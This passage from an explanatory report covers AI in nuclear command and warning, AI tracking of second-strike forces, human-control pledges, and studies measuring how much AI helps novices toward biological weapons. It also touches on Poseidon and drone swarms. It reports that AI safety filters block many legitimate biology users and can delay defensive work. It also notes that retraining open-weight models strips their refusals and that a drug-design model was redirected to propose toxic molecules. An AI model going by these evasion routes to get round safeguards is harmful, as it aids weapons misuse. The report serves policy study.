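| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39% with or without automation | About 9 points lower with automation |

Automation made MPs less willing to defy Putin, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Alternatively, some MPs may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since the MPs saw both versions.

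The effect was also limited. In the first public sample, 42–47% of participants still supported military action despite the threat.

The public's fear of an accidental launch rose by more than 13 points in the first sample, and that fear might discourage a government from automating its weapons. But it could also make the threat more effective, because the other side would want to end the crisis before something went wrong. Automation makes the threat more credible by removing anyone who could stop the launch, including somebody like Petrov who recognises a false alarm.

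### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also affect nuclear stability without any role in launching weapons. Second-strike forces survive mainly by hiding, on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, so an attacker does not know where to aim. If AI made them easy to find, they would no longer calm a crisis in the way described earlier.

Software could combine drone and satellite images quickly enough to follow missile trucks almost continuously. Horowitz describes how networks of sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. AI could then suggest where to search and help distinguish a submarine from background noise. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean research programme has tried to train software to track targets better than people can.

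An attacker that finds a missile truck may still fail to destroy it, because the truck can move before the attacker's missile arrives. If the truck can drive at 40 km/h and the missile takes 30 minutes, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km of where a satellite spotted it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys trucks within 3 km, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover that area. If the missile takes 10 minutes, five might be enough. The attacker could also keep tracking the truck and redirect the missile in flight, but only if communications work throughout the attack. The search would be narrower if the truck had to stay on roads, though tunnels and decoys would make it harder.

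The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 60 trucks, three will survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. Even with a 99% chance for each truck, at least one would survive about 45% of the time. Since one missile could destroy a city, a sensible leader would not take this risk unless they thought the other side was about to attack anyway.

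Horowitz is also doubtful about tracking submarines. Small underwater drones have little room for batteries and can't easily send data through water, and even watching narrow passages would take a very large number of sensors. These limits matter more for some countries than others. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find just one, while the United States has several at sea.

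When RAND held three workshops in 2017, experts were divided over whether AI could enable a country to track and target an enemy's nuclear forces. According to Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. A group that included a leading AI expert disagreed, because countries could learn to fool the tracking software. Participants at another workshop proposed attacking the sensors and communications instead. More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cited the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such tracking even if AI became far more intelligent than people.

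AI has advanced faster than many of these discussions assumed. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for machines to do mathematical research on their own. They were already doing it by 2026. He acknowledges that faster progress would make tracking a greater danger. But many of the obstacles he lists are physical, and better software alone does not increase an underwater drone's battery capacity or shorten a missile's flight time. It seems unlikely that any country can now reliably find all of a major power's submarines and mobile missiles, although much of the relevant evidence would be secret.

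A country may act on the fear of being tracked even if the tracking does not work. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that is nearly effective might be more dangerous than one that works, presumably because the two sides could disagree about whether an attack would succeed. The side that feared being tracked might put its missiles on higher alert or give its commanders advance permission to launch. Both steps would make an accident more likely.

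### Confidence and the temptation to automate

Horowitz argues that a country's confidence in its second-strike force largely determines how much risk it will take with AI in nuclear systems. A government that is sure its weapons would survive can wait for better evidence and has little reason to accept unreliable software, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may prefer a fast but fallible machine to no retaliation at all. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate than the United States, and he sees Russia's interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles as a sign of the same insecurity.

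Perimeter partly supports this argument. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, including many on submarines, so it had little reason to fear losing them all. It was less sure that anyone would be alive and able to order retaliation. Doubt about the chain of command might therefore be enough to tempt a government to automate, even if it is confident that its weapons would survive.

The argument also suggests a possible vicious circle. If country A improves its tracking of B's missiles, B may become less confident and automate its warning or retaliation. A then faces a rival that is more likely to launch by mistake, which gives A a reason to improve its tracking further.

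Horowitz adds that the danger depends on how well people understand the technology. Early on, they tend to trust it too much, which leads to automation bias. After some failures they may trust it too little, and ignore a system that could have helped them recognise a false alarm. Their trust matches what the technology can do only after they gain experience with it. This pattern is plausible for tools people use every day, but nuclear warning crews get little of that experience. A crew may work for decades without seeing a real attack, and a new version of the software may behave differently from the one they learned to trust.

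Horowitz acknowledges the lack of evidence for any of this, because governments have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems and keep most of the details secret. He also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike giving up control, and software that detects a launch sooner could give a president more time to think.

### The General Assembly's demand

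On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use these weapons. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define human control or provide for inspections.

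The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press summary. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

The opponents' reasons are not entirely clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "centralized control over a critical technology", but that objection concerned a broader resolution on military AI. The same worry may have influenced the vote on the nuclear command resolution. That resolution also describes disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, language that most nuclear-armed states dislike. States could therefore have opposed it without wanting to let machines launch nuclear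 weapons, and Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control in writing.

Some governments explained their positions, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico, which led the negotiations, had weakened the text in an unsuccessful attempt to win over nuclear-armed states. Switzerland also voted in favour but complained that the text attributed risks common to all computers, such as malfunctions and intrusion, to AI. It wanted more on how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

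The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly session that began in September 2026. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

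On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was significant for two rivals with few arms control agreements, but it covered only the decision. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that some other promises go further.

| Country | What it has promised | Whether the promise covers information given to leaders |
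|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Pakistan | Support for human control of decisions on nuclear use, and for a 2024 conference text that also covers informing them | Yes, through the conference text |
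| China | Human control over the decision, and over "all relevant weapons systems" | Not explicitly |
| Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement in nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| India | Human control of decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |

The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea. It also reports that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Even the broader promises are unclear about what counts as "critical" to informing a decision. Software that sorts radar signals might count, or a government might treat it as routine data processing.

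Outsiders cannot easily check what these governments are doing. According to a summary in the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks' *E-newsletter* (2026), the researcher Lora Saalman found that China and India had released little official information about their nuclear command systems, while the United States had historically published a great deal.

### Why a human launch decision is not enough

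A president can personally order a launch because of a machine's false warning. Suppose an AI system combines data from satellites, radars and spies and reports an attack with 97% confidence. A president with six minutes to decide may know less about the quality of the evidence than Petrov did.

Combining the data can also hide a mistake, because matching reports are weak evidence if they share a source of error, as with the two Patriot batteries. Suppose the AI uses the satellite's alarm to interpret an unclear radar signal, and concludes that the radar has detected missiles too. The chance of an attack in the earlier calculation would then stay close to 9% instead of rising to 99.9%, but the president could not tell that one report had influenced the other.

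Geist and Lohn suggest that an effective AI adviser could also make a crisis safer by reducing human error and the risk of miscalculation. It could remind a leader that an enemy would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, or that past false alarms had looked just like this one. However, many experts at the RAND workshops worried that an enemy could hack even a very capable adviser, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading information.

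A promise of human control would be more useful if it covered the warning as well as the launch. Governments could keep at least one source of warning separate from the AI, show officers the original sensor data alongside the AI's conclusions, and regularly test whether crews notice false alarms. They could do this without revealing where their submarines are. These measures would not guarantee that an officer would reject a mistaken warning, but they would give the officer evidence for doing so.

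## Artificial intelligence and the making of chemical and biological weapons

False warnings and hasty launches are dangers from states that already have weapons of mass destruction, whereas Guterres's claim that AI lowers the barrier to chemical and biological weapons is about people who do not yet have them. To test this claim, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a tool than without it. They also have to ask whether difficulty with that task was what had kept people from making the weapons.

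### The four stages of a weapons programme

Anyone who wants to use a chemical or biological weapon needs the knowledge to design and make it, the materials, a way to produce enough of it in working form, and a means of delivery, such as a missile or a drone. Lacking any one of these is enough to stop them.

Most would-be nuclear powers get stuck on materials, and knowledge stopped being the main obstacle decades ago. In 1964 a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Making it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and it accounted for more than 80% of the budget of the Manhattan Project,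 which built the first atomic bombs. A chatbot can explain enrichment, but producing the material would still require these plants.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas biological weapons are made from materials abundant in nature with common laboratory equipment. They consider skill one of the main barriers for a novice.

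The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much can go wrong after the first stage. It had trained scientists, a lot of money and its own chemical plant. Its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 hurt nobody, partly because the strain was harmless. Its nerve agent killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the agent was impure and the cult released it crudely. A purer agent and better delivery could have killed many more.

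The table gives invented chances that a determined group passes each stage, assuming it has passed the ones before.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 80% | 20% |
| Materials | 0.1% | 50% |
| Production | 50% | 5% |
| Delivery | 50% | 20% |
| All four stages | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| All four, if AI made knowledge certain | 0.025% | 0.5% |

Perfect knowledge makes the biological group five times as likely to succeed, but the nuclear group only 1.25 times as likely, because it already knew most of what it needed. If AI also raised the biological group's chance of succeeding at production from 5% to 15%, its total gain would be 15-fold. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with knowledge or also with practical work. The calculation doesn't include the number of groups that try, which AI might also increase by making the project look easier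 than it is.

### The chemical design experiment of 2022

The best-known evidence about chemical weapons comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues there described an experiment they had run for a conference on weapons and new technology. Their software generated molecules and scored them as possible medicines, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. They reversed the penalty so that the software searched for toxic molecules.

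In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 candidates. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) cited that figure as a warning four years later. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but did not show that the molecules were toxic.

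Some of the predictions are doubtful because software that learns from known poisons is least reliable about molecules unlike any of them, including those it scored as more toxic than existing weapons. Choosing the highest scores out of thousands also tends to select molecules whose toxicity was overestimated. If error accounted for half of the variation in scores, the top molecules would on average be only half as far above the mean as predicted.

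A molecule that really was so toxic might still be impossible to make, or might break down before it reached anyone. It is also unclear who would need such a molecule. Aum Shinrikyo used an agent that chemists had known for more than 50 years, and the group struggled to produce and deliver it. A new molecule could be more useful to a state that wanted to avoid lists of controlled chemicals, although the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

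The experimenters were also specialists using their own software, so the experiment provides little evidence about novices. No public trial appears to have compared people attempting relevant laboratory chemistry with and without AI. The evidence for the chemical half of Guterres's claim is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the biological half.

### Tests with written answers

The first controlled studies of AI and biological weapons, by RAND and OpenAI, asked people to write plans. The UN's 2025 science report cited both without giving their results, and they are now mainly of historical interest. In RAND's study, published in January 2024, 36 people in 12 teams planned a biological attack on paper. Eight teams had a language model and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.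 Teams using one of the two models scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored slightly lower. All the plans had serious flaws. Some participants lost time because the models refused to answer.

OpenAI's study, from the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version was a research model that did not refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, but each comparison was between groups of only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

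The models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could make use of this ability. The study used eight groups of written and computing tasks relevant to biological security, some lasting up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the computing tasks, each either with AI or with only the internet.

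Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the tests also had results from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three. The comparison is rough, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices were evidently ignoring good advice or asking poor questions. Nearly 90% of participants said that the models' safeguards had caused them little difficulty.

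This is strong evidence that by 2025 AI could give a novice much better answers about biology. It concerns what the table calls knowledge, and a person who writes down a correct procedure can still contaminate every sample when carrying it out.

### Trials at the laboratory bench

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. The researchers call the trial a pilot and say it was too small to produce a statistically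 significant result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, both groups worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. They received no instructions and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

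Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also grew cells about six days sooner.

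These results do not rule out a useful amount of help. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not originally planned. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (somewhat harmful) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. AI probably helped the novices somewhat, but not enough to make them competent virologists.

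*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey taken before the trial of 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed predicted that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them.

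| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in 12 teams | Wrote attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Wrote answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three days of bench work | 3 of 5 succeeded at first with AI, 1 of 5 without |
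| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of bench work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

The gap between the third row and the last is the most important result here. The two studies used models from about the same time, so newer models cannot explain the gap. Success on paper did not lead to success in the laboratory, at least for novices in 2025.

The bench trials also made some things easier than they would be in real life. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and paid participants a wage. They split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to take one product from start to finish. Participants also didn't have to hide anything. But a real group could work for longer than eight weeks and recruit somebody with experience.

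### Hands-on skill and AI as a coach

Sceptics attribute the bench results to tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist, for example, can tell at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

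*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a similar finding among working scientists. In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory. Current models also have trouble with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks by themselves, on 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the records behind each decision and had to propose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which came from what the laboratories had decided.

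A model can coach as well as inform. A novice whose experiment fails can describe what happened, upload a photograph and ask what to try next, which a textbook does not allow. About 60% of the AI group in the Active Site trial uploaded images. Early coaching was sometimes poor. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. They saw no such problem with o1, although some users complained that its answers were too long.

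*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also gives evidence that bad advice, as well as poor laboratory skills, held back the Active Site novices. It reanalyses the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing DNA pieces, which needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

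The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the average novice. But it suggests that tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than the headline result implied. So does the result for growing cells. Experts had expected this to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. If that is right, a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. Nobody appears to have published a comparable bench trial with the models of late 2026, so the best laboratory evidence is more than a year out of date. The 2025 result may not hold for newer models, though better advice will not necessarily solve every problem at the bench.

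### Trained scientists and AI agents

All of the bench trials tested novices, but trained biologists seem to be the greater concern. A novice needs help with almost everything, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two skills and can tell when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most already have careers they would not want to lose.

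No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained people with this kind of work in the laboratory, but it helps them considerably with written plans. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how well 33 biologists with doctorates could plan a biological catastrophe. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable.

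Some evidence also comes from real users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. The cases do not show that the scientists were developing weapons, because research into a vaccine can look much like research into a weapon. They also involved scientists, whereas most of the trials studied novices.

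AI agents might also operate specialised biology programs, such as those for designing proteins, for users who lack the expertise to run them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could choose and operate such programs. Many models scored about 80% when asked which program suited a given function, but all did worse when the question was posed as a realistic scenario. When the models ran two of the programs, they often succeeded, but not consistently. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user could not count on improving the results.

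Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute found similar limits. Models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The article also reports that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

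In one case, researchers went further and used AI trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses worked in the laboratory and do not infect people. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer with some training in the subject, argues that they were not really new. In the writer's view, the AI was trained on so many close relatives of one virus that it produced variations on it. The writer still thinks such work should stop before it succeeds in making new viruses.

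### Developers' ratings and safeguards

Anthropic sorts its models by how much they could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second level, CB-2, could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 CB-1. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. In September it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

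A CB-1 rating does not necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial, in which AI did not help significantly more novices to finish. The trial used models about a year older, and the rating is a precautionary judgement about what a model could do. A person can also get meaningful help and still fail. Anthropic makes these judgements about its own products, and it can change the standard. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for novel weapons, at a time when the company's models were coming close to it. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but a limit that a company can revise is weaker than one set by somebody else.

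Because of these ratings, Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable, which anyone can use, has filters for dangerous biology, while Claude Mythos goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it sent questions that triggered Fable's filters to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical researchers to apply for access to Mythos.

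Such filters mostly block legitimate users. If one biology user in 100,000 intends harm, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about 1,000 of them for every dangerous user it could catch. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August for this reason, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable still would not help with work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate and dangerous research overlap most.

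Outside the companies, opinion is more divided. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is backed by more than 30 countries. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, it found that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions, help to fix failed experiments and answer technical questions, which lowers barriers to making these weapons. But practical obstacles remain, so it is very uncertain how much the danger has grown. Another summary, Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gives the report's figure that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough.

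Guterres's statement that AI "can" lower the barrier is therefore right about knowledge and probably right about some laboratory work, though nobody has measured how much current models lower it. There is no public evidence that AI has yet enabled anyone to make a working chemical or biological weapon that they could not have made without it.

### Open-weight models

Filters and vetting work only while a company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it, which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The original developer cannot see what users ask, block them or recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

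Lee and colleagues saw part of this difference in their tests, where the leading closed models often refused questions that involved some risk, or a filter stopped them, especially when the tasks concerned viruses. The safeguards on closed models can therefore delay a danger but may not prevent it. If a closed model becomes able to give dangerous help in January and an open one catches up in September, the safeguards have delayed the danger by eight months, which is valuable if governments use the time.

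Open models also have advantages. Scientists can study them, adapt them to their own data and use them without sending confidential results to a company. Laboratories in poorer countries can run them without paying for access. If AI gives as little help with laboratory work as the 2025 trial suggested, a ban on open models would do considerable harm for little benefit. The case for restricting them gets stronger as models improve, but restrictions would have to come before release to do much good.

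Governments can also act at the other stages. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders, and governments control the sale of some chemicals and the possession of some pathogens. These checks work whether a buyer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. But they are far from complete, and Gounder points to gaps in American rules on DNA screening and risky research.

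### Defensive uses

The same technology can help stop an outbreak, natural or deliberate. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) that AI is changing everyday public health work and the systems used to monitor for new diseases. Software can search hospital records, laboratory results and sewage samples for unusual patterns that a person might need weeks to notice.

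Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an alarm that comes nine days sooner arrives when there are an eighth as many cases. But a more sensitive system raises more false alarms, and health officials who have investigated 20 of them may be slow to act on the next alarm.

AI can also help to design vaccines and drugs, although design is rarely the slowest part. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time in between, and better design software would not have shortened them much. An attacker faces similar practical barriers, but does not have to prove that a product is safe.

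Some safeguards against misuse also hinder defence. A virologist working on a vaccine needs help with much the same questions as one working on a weapon, and under Anthropic's arrangement has to apply for access to Mythos. Applying is a minor task for a large institute, but a small hospital laboratory that has never applied could lose days waiting for access during an outbreak.

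## Nuclear-armed drones and mass drone attacks

An automated vehicle could carry a nuclear warhead, as several states feared in the UN's 2024 report, and Russia is building such a weapon. Very large numbers of small autonomous weapons might also kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction. This possibility rests on an argument about numbers, which can be partly tested against recent drone attacks.

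### Poseidon

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a nuclear warhead. It is about 24 metres long, and Russia intended it to carry a 2-megaton warhead, according to Janes. That is more than 100 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon for use after an initial exchange of nuclear warheads. It has a reported range of 10,000 km, so it could cross an ocean, passing underneath any missile defence.

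Poseidon does not yet appear to be in service. Vladimir Putin said that a submarine launched one in a test on 28 October 2025 and that Poseidon's reactor ran "for a certain period of time". He did not describe a voyage across an ocean. The War Zone sees the announcement as part of a pattern of nuclear signalling. In July 2026 Putin said that Russia was still working to finish the weapon, according to the state news agency Sputnik. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines built to carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, six years after it was due to join the navy. Russian experts expect the first patrols before 2030, the Chinese news site ifeng reports.

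Some of the claims about Poseidon are hard to believe or contradict each other. Russian state media gave its top speed as 107 knots, while the ifeng article gives 60 to 70. Early press reports described a 100-megaton warhead. State media also said Poseidon would drown coastal cities in a tsunami. But an earthquake lifts the sea over hundreds of kilometres, whereas an explosion disturbs a much smaller area and makes shorter waves, which lose more of their energy before they reach land. A 2-megaton explosion in a harbour would devastate a port city without a tsunami. Nilsen's newspaper, the Barents Observer, has reported an expert's view that Poseidon is mainly a psychological weapon.

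### Why it has to steer itself

Sea water absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls to 37% over a distance called the skin depth:

δ = 1/√(π*f*μσ)

Here *f* is the signal's frequency, μ is the water's magnetic permeability and σ is its electrical conductivity. At 20 kilohertz, a typical frequency for messages to submarines, the skin depth is about 1.8 metres, so less than 1% of the signal's strength remains at ten metres. At 82 hertz, which Russia uses to reach deeper submarines, the skin depth is about 28 metres. That signal is usable at 100 metres but not at 1,000, Poseidon's reported maximum depth. It also carries very little information, and the transmitter is far too big for a torpedo, so Poseidon could not reply the same way. Sound travels further under water, but it would take almost two hours to cover 10,000 km and could reveal the torpedo's position.

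Poseidon therefore has to navigate, avoid obstacles and cope with faults by itself. This does not necessarily make it an autonomous weapon. If people enter a city's location before launch, the torpedo does not select its target and is closer to a very slow cruise missile. But the Russian experts say it could also attack groups of warships. Because ships move, a torpedo that had been out of contact for days would have to find and identify them itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead.

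### Assured retaliation without recall

Like Perimeter, Poseidon could make a crisis safer by assuring leaders that they can wait and still retaliate. It is also poorly suited to a surprise attack from a distance. At 60 to 70 knots, it would need more than three days to travel 10,000 km, while a ballistic missile takes about half an hour.

Poseidon probably adds little assurance, however, because Russia already has more than a thousand warheads on long-range missiles and the United States has only a few dozen interceptors to defend its territory against them. Poseidon would matter more if the United States built the much larger missile defense system it announced in 2025.

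The slow speed is also dangerous because Poseidon could still be on its way days after the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives much sooner. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre describes the "always/never dilemma": nuclear weapons should always work when a leader orders their use and never work otherwise. For Poseidon, the dilemma is what the torpedo should do if it receives no signal. If it turns back, an enemy can prevent the retaliation by destroying the transmitter, but if it carries on, its owner may be unable to stop it.

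A compromise would be to have it carry on unless it receives an order to stop. Suppose Russia launches six, the *Khabarovsk*'s reported load, and each has an independent 90% chance of receiving the order. The chance that all six stop is only 53%.

One of the Russian experts suggests that Poseidon could also wait in the ocean for a signal to attack. This would leave a reactor and a warhead unattended, and another navy might find them. Waiting on the sea floor might also breach the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans placing nuclear weapons there outside a coastal zone. No treaty limits how many Poseidons Russia can build. The last US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and it did not cover torpedoes. Asia Times calls Poseidon a test of arms control as well as of deterrence.

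*Drones of Mass Destruction*, published in War on the Rocks, raises the possibility that drones could also carry chemical or biological agents. But the treaties against these weapons apply regardless of the delivery method, and an attacker would still have to make the agent.

### Harm without operators

Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous weapons could themselves become weapons of mass destruction. Because they need no human supervisor, a few people could launch a million of them at once. Russell imagines a swarm that kills every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leaves the buildings intact. He adds that such attacks could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing a clear threshold. If so, the two sides would have no recognised limit at which they might stop.

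A simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

deaths = *N* × *s* × *k*

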